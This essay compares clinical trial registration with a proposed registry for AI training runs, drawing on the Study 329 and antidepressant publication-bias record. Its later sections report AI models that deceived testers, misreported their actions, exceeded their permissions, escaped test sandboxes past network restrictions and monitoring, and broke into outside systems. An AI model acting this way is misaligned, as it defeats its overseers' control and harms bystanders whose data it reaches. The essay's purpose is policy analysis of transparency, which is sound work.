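# Clinical trial registration as a model for registering AI training runs

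## What clinical trial registration and AI training runs are

Clinical trial registration means entering a medical study in a public database at or near its start, before its results can be known. US federal law requires the organisers of many trials to register them and later post the results in the same database, whether or not the treatment worked. Lawmakers and journal editors added these requirements in stages from 1997 on, the later ones mainly because drug companies were found to have left unfavourable results unpublished.

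Developers of large AI models also leave some results unpublished. They publish test results for the models they release but seldom publish anything about models they train and then drop. A registry of training runs, the long computing jobs that produce these models, might put dropped models on the public record, as trial registries do for trials with unwelcome results. Judging the idea requires knowing how trial registration works and how developers make a model, two processes that on the surface have little in common.

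### Clinical trials and publication bias

A clinical trial is a study that assigns people in advance to one or more treatments, or to a comparison such as a placebo, to learn how the treatments affect their health. Drug companies usually proceed in phases. In phase 1 they give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2 they look for early signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients. In phase 3 they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators base most approval decisions on these trials. Phase 4 studies look for rare or slow-to-appear harms after the drug goes on sale. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market, so companies have records of many trials of drugs that were never sold.

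Study 329 illustrates the parts of a clinical trial. Its sponsor, the company or institution that starts a trial and is responsible for it, was SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The trial tested paroxetine, an antidepressant that the company sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. According to *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), the trial ran at 12 North American psychiatry centres from April 1994 to February 1998. The investigators randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo.

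The protocol, or written plan of the trial, named two primary outcomes, which are the main measurements a trial chooses in advance as its test of success. The first was the change in a patient's total score on the Hamilton depression scale, a standard rating of how severe a depression is. The second was the share of patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Investigators who choose the main measure after seeing the data can pick one that looks good only by chance. If a drug does nothing and investigators test twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the probability that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

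Publication bias is the distortion of public evidence that occurs because researchers publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. Fernández-González (2023), in *Registering transparency*, a history of the World Health Organization's part in trial registration, takes her definition from Kay Dickersin and Y. Min, who in 1993 described a tendency of investigators or editors to leave results unpublished because of their direction or strength. Dickersin and Min found that investigators, not editors, were responsible for the failures to publish. In selective reporting, a related problem, researchers publish a trial but include only the data that favour the treatment.

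### How registration became mandatory

Proposals for clinical trial registries predate the laws requiring registration. According to Fernández-González, Thomas Chalmers was the first to propose a registry covering all of medicine, in a 1977 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. John Simes called for an international registry in 1986, after comparing published with registered trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer and reaching different conclusions from the two sets.

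Congress passed the first federal registration requirement in 1997, in section 113 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, to help patients find experimental treatments. The official timeline *History, Policies, and Laws* says the section covered trials testing whether experimental drugs worked against serious or life-threatening diseases. Sponsors had to submit their information within 21 days of the protocol's approval, according to *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting* (Sheehan, 2008), a summary for the US National Library of Medicine. The library, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), opened the registry to the public as ClinicalTrials.gov on 29 February 2000. At first the registry held mainly NIH-funded studies and had no place for results.

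Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, changed what people wanted from a registry. Fernández-González recounts that a 1998 internal company memo advised against disclosing that the trial had failed to show a benefit, because doing so would be "commercially unacceptable". The 2001 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* presented the drug as effective and well tolerated, although one of its tables contained data on suicidal behaviour. Study 329 was the only one of the company's paediatric trials of paroxetine to be published. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* counts at least five such trials and reports that the unpublished ones showed no efficacy and suggested a possible increase in suicidal behaviour.

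On 2 June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued GSK, accusing it of "repeated and persistent fraud" in concealing trial results (Dyer 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline faces US lawsuit over concealment of trial results*). GSK settled in August for $2.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law (Dyer 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*).

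The more lasting part of the settlement was a duty to publish. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* required GSK to post online a summary of every clinical study report for the trials of its drugs that it had sponsored and completed after 27 December 2000, along with summaries of older ones that mattered to a doctor's judgement about a drug it was promoting. Its chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years. For future trials of a drug already on the market, the summary was due within ten months of the trial's completion. For a new drug, it was due within ten months of the first sale, so there was no deadline for a drug that GSK tested and then abandoned.

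In 2012, GSK settled civil and criminal cases for $3 billion, including a charge that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil (paroxetine) for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Le Noury and colleagues later obtained the trial's full data and reanalysed it. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance, and patients on paroxetine had suffered more serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Several of the reanalysts had a stake in the matter, including one who was an expert witness against GSK and another who had done paid work for plaintiffs' lawyers, but they deposited their data and code for anyone to check. The journal first attached a warning to the 2001 article, an expression of concern, on 30 September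 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher.

The company left several trials unpublished and published one in misleading form. Registering a trial at its start lets readers look for a missing report. If the entry also records the primary outcome, they can compare the planned measure with the published one.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which then represented eleven journals, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* argues that people join trials out of altruism and trust, so researchers owe them an honest report. That begins with disclosing that every study exists, including those that reflect badly on a sponsor's product. The policy gave researchers a professional reason to register trials where the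 law did not require it. It applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, as ICMJE's *Is This Clinical Trial Fully Registered?* (2005) confirmed. These trials had to be registered before the first patient enrolled.

The World Health Organization set a minimum of 20 items for a registry entry in 2006 and opened a portal for searching several national registries together in 2007. In 2008 the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main statement on the ethics of research with human subjects, to require that trials be registered before they recruit participants. The same revision made it an ethical duty to publish negative and inconclusive results.

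Congress expanded these requirements in Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). Sponsors had to register a wider range of trials, faced new penalties and, for the first time in federal law, had to post summary results. ClinicalTrials.gov began accepting results in September 2008. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the detailed regulation, known as the Final Rule, in September 2016. It took effect on 18 January 2017, and sponsors had until 18 April 2017 to comply, according to the official summary *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*.

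The Final Rule closed a gap much like the one in the New York settlement. *History, Policies, and Laws*, in a version that predates the rule, lists as an open question whether sponsors should have to submit results for products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved. The rule required this in 2016, and *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of American academic organisations, describes the requirement as an expansion of the earlier duty. American law therefore took almost two decades after the first registry requirement to cover the results of failed drugs, which are the closest thing in medicine to AI models that their developers drop.

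For an applicable clinical trial, the name in US law for a trial that it covers, the basic duty now has three parts:

1. Register. The sponsor, or an investigator whom the sponsor designates, enters the trial within 21 days after the first participant enrols, and states the primary and secondary outcomes with the measure and the time point for each.
2. Keep the entry current. Georgia Tech's *ClinicalTrial.gov Requirements*, a guide for the university's own researchers, gives the minimum as one update every 12 months.
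3. Report the results. These are generally due within a year of the primary completion date, the day on which investigators collect the last data for the primary outcome.

The report must cover the primary and secondary outcomes, deaths from any cause, all serious adverse events, and any less serious adverse event that occurred in 5 per cent of participants. Sponsors have one year to report, whatever the trial found. However, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), most of them FDA officials, explain in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* that a sponsor seeking approval for a new product or a new use may certify a delay of up to two years after primary completion, and that sponsors can also request an extension or a waiver.

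### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images or sound, as numbers and computes an output using billions or even trillions of adjustable values called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a program that adjusts them. A training run is one continuous computing job, or a planned series of them, that sets or changes a model's weights.

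The first large run is pretraining. The developer gathers trillions of words of text and splits them into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program calculates the error, called the loss, by comparing this prediction with the token that follows. The program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the loss and moves the weight slightly that way. Thousands of chips repeat this cycle for weeks or months. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, and may answer a question with a list of further questions.

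Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Each token requires about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works backwards through the model to find the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. (If a design uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.) The developer chooses the number of weights and tokens before training starts, so it can estimate the total in advance. This makes the total convenient for setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

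Post-training is everything done after that first large run to shape how the model behaves. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A developer can post-train one base model in several ways to produce several different models.

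During training, the program periodically saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Staff can use a checkpoint to resume a run after a hardware failure, compare an earlier version with a later one, go back to an earlier version, or start a new branch from it. This matters for any registry because a model under development is a family of versions, whereas a drug candidate is one substance from the first phase to the last. Stopping a run does not erase the versions it has already produced.

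Developers test the versions as they go. Some tests measure ordinary skill in mathematics, programming or reasoning. Others are safety evaluations, which look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for troubling conduct, such as deceiving users or acting beyond the model's permissions. The developer's own staff run most of these tests, sometimes with outside evaluators. When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model, the safety evaluations and their results, and the company's safeguards.

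### Abandoned models

An abandoned model is one whose developer chose to stop training it, or finished it but chose not to release it. The loss may stop falling, the finished model may score no better than a cheaper one, or the developer may move the chips to a newer project that has overtaken the model. A safety evaluation may also reveal a problem that the developer cannot fix or does not want to release. The model counts as abandoned whatever the developer's reason, much as the FDAAA deadline applies whatever the trial's result.

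A checkpoint that engineers continue training past is not an abandoned model, because work on the model continued. A finished model waiting for its launch date is not abandoned either. A finished model that a company keeps for its own staff does count, because the public will not get it, although the term fits poorly when people use the model every day.

The public normally learns nothing about these models, because almost all information about a model becomes available only at release. Companies write system cards for launches, so they have no customary occasion to write one for a model they don't launch. Outside researchers can test a released model by sending it questions, but they can't do this with a model kept on a company's private servers. Clinical trials involve patients, hospitals and ethics committees, any of whom might notice that a trial had ended without a report, but a training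 run needs none of them. Any information that does come out tends to come through the press or by the developer's choice. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

A duty modeled on clinical trial registration would require a developer to register a large training run at or near its start, update the entry while the run continued or when it stopped, and file an outcome report by a fixed date, even if no one ever used the model. It is unclear whether such a duty could cover abandoned models, because a training run may branch, restart or change its purpose halfway through, whereas a trial follows a written protocol to a primary outcome and a completion date.

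## What unpublished trials hid, and what unreported training runs may hide

A registry's designers must first decide what harm it should prevent, because that determines which training runs developers have to register and what they have to report about them. Researchers have measured the harm of unpublished trials unusually well for one group of drugs, because a regulator held the full record, which they could compare with what journals had published.

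### The antidepressant record

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called publication bias the "file drawer problem". In the worst case he described, journals publish only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance, and the 95 per cent that found none stay in researchers' file drawers. According to *In the Literature* (2009), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, researchers then had few ways to estimate how many papers went unpublished.

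The FDA had something close to an inventory of trials, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support of its application. The company must set out its methods in advance in the protocol and later submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared this record with the medical journals for 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner, the lead author, had been a medical reviewer at the agency.

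The team started with the FDA's reviews of 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials involving 12,564 patients and looked for an article matching each trial. They searched databases and reference lists, then contacted the company, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. They counted a trial as unpublished if none of these steps turned up an article.

The FDA had judged each trial by its primary outcome. It called 38 positive and 24 negative. The other 12 were questionable, mostly because the drug had failed on the primary outcome but done well on several secondary ones.

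| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 36 trials that were not positive, 22 were never published and 11 were published as successes. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them favourable, a success rate of 94 per cent. The FDA put the rate at 51 per cent. The 11 misleading articles presented a favourable result in place of the primary outcome, which the drug had missed, and nine of them left out the primary result altogether.

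Turner and colleagues also measured how much this inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. They expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual patients vary. The average effect size was 0.31 in the whole FDA record and 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third larger. For individual drugs, the excess ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. If patients' scores on a depression scale had a standard deviation of 8 points (a figure chosen for illustration), the average advantage over placebo would be about 2.5 points in the FDA record and about 3.3 in the journals.

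The gap had two causes, which the figures roughly separate. By the FDA's numbers, published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and unpublished ones 0.15, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the rise, to 0.41, came from articles that reported better figures than the FDA had for the same trials. A bare list of trials would have revealed the missing ones, but readers would also have needed each trial's planned outcome and result to detect the inflated figures.

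Overstated effects in journals also lead researchers to make later trials too small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, a trial needs roughly 16 ÷ (effect size)² patients in each group. An investigator who relied on the published effect size of 0.41 would recruit about 95 per group, but the FDA's figure of 0.31 implies about 166. If the true effect is 0.31, a trial with 95 patients per group has only about a 57 per cent chance of detecting it.

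All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team pooled each drug's trials. The team could not tell whether authors, companies or editors had kept the missing trials out of print. It also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so a few of the "unpublished" trials had probably appeared in some form. These numbers cover only antidepressants, but *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples for about 50 treatments in 40 conditions. That review collects known cases, so it shows that the problem is widespread but doesn't measure how common it is.

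A 2018 follow-up, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 trials negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published in journals. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because their authors omitted bad outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones, and five more had abstracts that called the treatment effective. Ten of the 52 were therefore published without either distortion. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared newer trials with older ones, which bears on whether registration has reduced the bias.

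The FDA had all 74 trials and approved the drugs knowing how many had failed. Outsiders could also get its reviews. Turner's team got those of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and found those of the four newer drugs on the FDA's website. But doctors and the people who wrote their textbooks and treatment guidelines relied on the incomplete record in journals, so the FDA's complete one did little for them. Whether an AI registry should be open to everyone is a separate decision, but the antidepressant case shows that what a regulator knows does not always spread by itself.

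### Unreported tests of a released model

All 12 antidepressants were on sale, and doctors who knew about the hidden trials might have prescribed differently. The AI equivalent is a model in public use whose developer has published only some of the test results, or has published the best of several versions without disclosing the others.

Outsiders can seldom see this happen, but they got a glimpse in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page and found that the model's listed hallucination rate, a measure of how often it states falsehoods, fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent in about three hours. The rate listed for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. Astra's rate thus went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the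 available model's performance, and it may well have been correcting a mistake. But readers could compare the two versions only because an internet archive had happened to copy the page. OpenAI had no duty to record which measurement it had planned to report.

The best evidence of selection among versions comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model uses millions of these votes to calculate a score for each AI model. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. Developers care a good deal about these scores, and the press reports them.

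Arena let a company test many variants of a model, see the scores privately, and publish only the one it chose. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected samples of Arena's contests from January to March 2025 and looked for models under disguised names. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

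This is the problem of the twenty outcomes again, with variants in place of measurements. Any score contains some luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, so a developer that submits several variants and keeps the highest score tends to keep the luckiest one. Even if all the variants are equally good, the best observed score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true score with ten variants, and about 2 above it with 27.

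The team tested this on the site itself by submitting the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The team then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in Cohere's own selection. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The score for each identical copy had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11. At that precision, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level.

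Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, along with the private variants that Cohere entered for the experiment. Their simulated figures deserve more caution than their experiments. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another, and these cannot both be right.

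Arena published a reply criticising the simulation. It said the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves, and that the size of the gain depended almost wholly on that spread. Arena's own estimate of the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that helping developers find their best model was a good thing. It said the difference between the identical copies was within the expected noise because their margins of error overlapped.

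The last point is true, but it is no defence, because selection benefits from noise. A developer who can discard the lower of two scores for the same model gains from the overlap that Arena describes. Arena's point about fresh votes is stronger. Votes cast after the release play no part in choosing the variant, so as they accumulate they pull the score back to its true level.

Arena changed some of its rules afterwards. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of 30 April, a score from anonymous testing stays marked as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, but the policy does not specify how many. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it retires from its contests. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard before its official launch must confirm in writing that it is the one it intends to release. Arena has not adopted the first demand in *The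 Leaderboard Illusion*, which was to publish every score permanently and let nobody withdraw one. Developers may still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score settles. An undated copy of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows the same. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2025 meeting.

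So the released model's score becomes reliable over time, but the other variants stay hidden. A registry could help readers even without those variants' scores. A reader who knows that a company tried 27 versions can discount the winner's early score by about 2 standard deviations, but wouldn't know how much to discount it without that count.

The comparison with medicine is weaker for sibling variants. The unpublished trials in Turner's study tested the same drug that doctors prescribed, but a sibling variant is a different set of weights, and its poor score may be weak evidence about the model that the company released. Unreported tests of the released model are a closer parallel. If a company ran a safety evaluation five times with different settings and published the mildest result, that would correspond almost exactly to the switched outcomes in the antidepressant articles.

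### Results from models nobody will use

Turner's 12 drugs don't include any that companies abandoned before applying to sell them, because the FDA assembles no table of trials for a drug without an application. Doctors can't be misled about a drug that nobody can prescribe, so it is fair to ask who is worse off if its results go unpublished.

In 1980 British doctors gave a heart drug called lorcainide, or a placebo, to 95 patients who had just had heart attacks, hoping that it would prevent dangerous heart rhythms. Nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The doctors thought the difference might be chance, the company dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and no one published the trial. Over the following years doctors gave other drugs of the same type to many heart-attack patients, until a large American trial reported in 1989 that two of these drugs raised the death rate.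 The British investigators published their results in 1993 as an example of publication bias. Earlier publication could have warned doctors about the related drugs.

The question became concrete for AI in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in the company's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also better at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression while it keeps refining the underlying model.

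Neither account gives a rate, a number of tests or a description of the test. Companies commonly publish such details for the models they release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a new suite of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its instructions and permissions. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, in adversarial tests where it could not finish the task any other way. Readers can therefore learn much less about the model whose developer judged it unfit for release than about the better-behaved ones.

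Other developers, regulators and forecasters could use the missing figures. If a training method that makes a model more persistent also makes it more likely to exceed its permissions, every company using a similar method would want to know, but each may now have to find out for itself. (The reports describe both changes in GPT-6.1 Astra without establishing that one caused the other.) Regulators need to know how often training produces models that behave dangerously, and whether developers stop such models, before they can decide how strict a rule should be. Forecasters use past rates to estimate how AI capabilities and risks will develop, and they have only the public rates.

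An example shows how far off those rates could be. Suppose developers train ten similar models and run the same test for deceptive behaviour on each. Four models deceive in 12 per cent of tests and six in 2 per cent. The developers shelve three of the four more deceptive models and report nothing about them.

- Full record: (4 × 12% + 6 × 2%) ÷ 10 = 6%
- Public record: (1 × 12% + 6 × 2%) ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4%

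The public average is a little over half the true average. The share of runs that went badly is understated even more, at one in seven in the public record compared with four in ten in the full record.

Suppose that five of the ten runs used a new method of reinforcement learning, and that all four bad models came from those five. With the full record, another developer would see four bad results in five runs with the new method and none in the five without it. If the method made no difference, the chance of all four falling on that side would be 5 in 210, or about 2 per cent, which is low enough to justify investigating. In the public record, only two models used the new method, and one of them was bad. The chance of that would be 2 in 7 if the method made no difference, which is too high to prompt an investigation.

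The example assumes that the developers shelved the three models for reasons connected with their results. If they had stopped the runs only to save money, regardless of how the models behaved, the public average would rest on fewer cases but would not be biased. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the reason for dropping a model is sometimes connected with its results, but one case cannot show how often. Nobody outside the companies knows how many large runs end because the model was unsafe and how many because it was mediocre. A registry would begin to answer that question even if it recorded only the number of abandoned models and the reason for each.

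The 3.4 per cent figure is correct for the models that people can use, and the shelved ones are irrelevant to a customer choosing among them. A careful developer should shelve such models. The figure misleads only someone who takes it as a measure of what this kind of training tends to produce.

There are stronger doubts about whether results from one model would apply to another. Lorcainide's results were a warning about related drugs because those drugs acted on the human heart in a similar way. Two language models may differ in their data, their size and every stage of post-training, and outsiders do not know how far a fault in one predicts a fault in another. Developers also write many of their own tests, so 12 per cent on one company's test and 2 per cent on another's may not be comparable, whereas the antidepressant trials mostly used a few standard rating scales. A duty to report bad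 results could also discourage developers from looking for them, since those that test most thoroughly would have the most to report. The case for outcome reports on abandoned models is therefore weaker than the case for full reporting on released ones, but it grows stronger the more alike the models are and the more tests their developers share.

### The debt to participants

Medicine has a second reason to register trials, which holds even if nobody uses the results. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised October 2024) allows a study only if its importance outweighs the risks and burdens to participants. It also requires researchers to register trials and publish unwelcome results, which fits with this rule. Participants accept risk so that others may learn something, and they have done so for nothing if the sponsor buries the result.

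Turner and colleagues counted 3,449 patients in the 23 unpublished trials and another 1,843 in the trials behind the 11 misleading articles, together 42 per cent of all the volunteers in the trials they reviewed. They answered the excuse that some trials were too flawed to merit publication by saying that fairness to people who had put themselves at risk called for "a cogent public reason" in each case.

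This argument applies just as well to failed drugs, because a patient who took lorcainide ran the same risk whether or not the company went on to sell it. The first ground is weakest for abandoned products, so it matters a great deal whether the second also applies to AI.

At first glance, the comparison with clinical trials fails because a training run enrols nobody. Engineers feed text to a program on a company's own computers, and no one takes a pill or signs a consent form. The closest equivalent to participants may be the people who wrote the text and the workers who rate the model's answers. But most of the writers never volunteered, the raters do it for pay, and neither group runs a medical risk. For most of the field's history, these differences would have been enough to reject the comparison.

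In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never released, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity testing (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). By September it had found a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

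These models were being tested, but on 20 September a model still in training also got out. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent was a research model, separate from GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI never resumes the run, the model will be abandoned in the full sense, after already having had contact with the outside world.

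Mills's anonymous sources put the scale much higher. They told her that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an evaluator would call problematic, and that many were not yet public. That figure includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke misconduct, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. But the confirmed episodes involve real people. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents leaked online 53 images from ChatGPT users, and Rai reports that an experimental model got into an Australian health system database.

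So the objection is too strong as it stands. Some runs and tests do put outsiders at risk, and the patients in a health database had less say than a trial volunteer, who at least consented. But these outsiders are still not participants in the sense of the Declaration. A volunteer is owed the result because she helped to produce it, and a bystander whose records a model opened did not. The developer owes him notice of what happened, help in repairing it and some assurance that it will not recur. The reporting of industrial accidents or data breaches is a closer model for that duty than trial registration.

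The difference affects what a registry could require on this ground. Trial sponsors have an obligation to volunteers from the day the first person enrols, however uneventful the trial. Developers have an obligation to bystanders only once a run has reached them or plausibly could, which is true of an agent with tools and a network connection and far less true of a model that predicts text on isolated machines. That obligation would justify reporting every incident that affects outsiders, even if the developer later drops the model. It would not by itself justify an outcome report on a run that stayed inside the company and failed. Most of the confirmed cases arose while developers were testing a model, so a registry whose entries closed on the last day of training would miss them.

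## Deciding which training runs must be registered

A sponsor can tell whether US law covers a trial before the first patient enrols, because the answer depends on a few facts the sponsor already knows. A developer would also need to know before a training run starts whether it must be registered, because a company can drop an unregistered run without leaving a trace. Proposals for AI instead rely on the size of the run, the abilities of the model or the size of the company, and each choice leaves out different runs.

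### The test for an applicable clinical trial

The definition is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). A drug trial is an applicable clinical trial if it meets four conditions:

1. It is interventional, meaning that investigators assign the treatments and do not merely observe ordinary care.
2. It studies a drug or biological product that the FDA regulates.
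3. It has a link to the United States. This can be a trial site there, a product made there and exported for the study, or an investigational new drug application, the file that a company opens with the FDA to test an unapproved drug.
4. It is in any phase except phase 1.

The test for medical devices is similar, but it excludes early feasibility studies instead of phase 1 trials. It also covers studies in which the FDA has ordered a company to monitor a device used in children after it goes on sale, even if those studies are not trials.

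The number of patients, the cost and the result do not affect whether a trial is covered. Each condition matches a field in the registry entry, so the *ACT Determination Checklist*, a university's guide for its researchers, can present the test as yes-or-no questions. A trial that is not covered at first can become covered later, for example by opening an American site, because the regulation applies to a trial that meets the conditions "at any point in time".

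Califf and colleagues estimate, from a preliminary internal analysis, that under 15 per cent of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 meet the law's test. The estimate includes only studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, so it does not measure the share of all medical research that the law covers. The rest include observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and phase 1 trials, which researchers registered for other reasons, such as the journal editors' policy.

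The registry mixes trials the law covers with trials it doesn't, so someone who finds an old entry without results cannot conclude that the sponsor broke the law. Even the FDA consults unpublished documents, such as protocols, to decide whether a trial is covered, and must gather evidence that it is before enforcing the rules. Califf and colleagues also cite interviews with trial staff in which confusion about the requirements and the submission process was the main obstacle to compliance. They suggest that institutions register and report every trial, so that staff don't have to work out which ones the law covers.

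No group like the journal editors has to approve an AI model before a company launches it, so a training run that the law did not cover would probably go unregistered. The legal definition of which runs must be registered would therefore matter more for AI than it has for medicine.

### Why the law leaves out phase 1 trials

The main proposals for a wider registry left out the earliest trials even before Congress wrote the 2007 law. The National Academies' *Current Registry Activities* compares plans from the journal editors, the drug industry, the World Health Organization and members of the House of Representatives. Each plan excluded either phase 1 trials or the broader group of exploratory trials, which companies run to generate ideas for later studies.

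The Institute of Medicine's *Content of a Clinical Trial Registry* (2006) describes a June 2005 workshop at which industry representatives defended the exclusion. They said that exploratory trials could not settle whether a drug was safe or effective, and about 90 per cent of the compounds in them failed. Many of these trials were short and used a few healthy volunteers, so listing them could give patients a false impression of how many trials they could join. The chairman of the biotechnology industry's trade body added that registering trials of unapproved drugs would reveal companies' know-how and strategies.

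Others at the workshop wanted more trials included. Sharon Terry, who led a patients' group, warned that small exploratory studies might increasingly test real hypotheses. Robert Temple of the FDA said that companies often used exploratory phase 2 trials as part of the critical evidence for a drug. P. Pearl O'Rourke, of a hospital group, suggested a shorter, more general record for phase 1 trials.

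The workshop reached no agreement on exploratory trials. The line between them and confirmatory trials "is not a bright one", according to the Institute of Medicine's *Conclusion and Next Steps* (2006). The journal editors planned to judge borderline trials case by case and compare their decisions after two or three years. Congress chose a rule that was easier to apply, which excluded phase 1 drug trials and included later phases.

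The 90 per cent failure rate, which the industry gave as a reason to leave these trials out, is a reason to include them for anyone interested in abandoned drugs. A company can give a compound to volunteers, find that it harms them and abandon it without having to register the trial. The FDA normally knows about the trial, because it reviews the plan before anyone takes a new compound, but other companies and their volunteers may not know.

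In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, in its first human trial, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. The official inquiry learned of an unpublished test about ten years earlier in which one person became ill after receiving an antibody that acted on some of the same immune-cell receptors. Both were first tests in humans, which the 2007 law still does not require to be registered.

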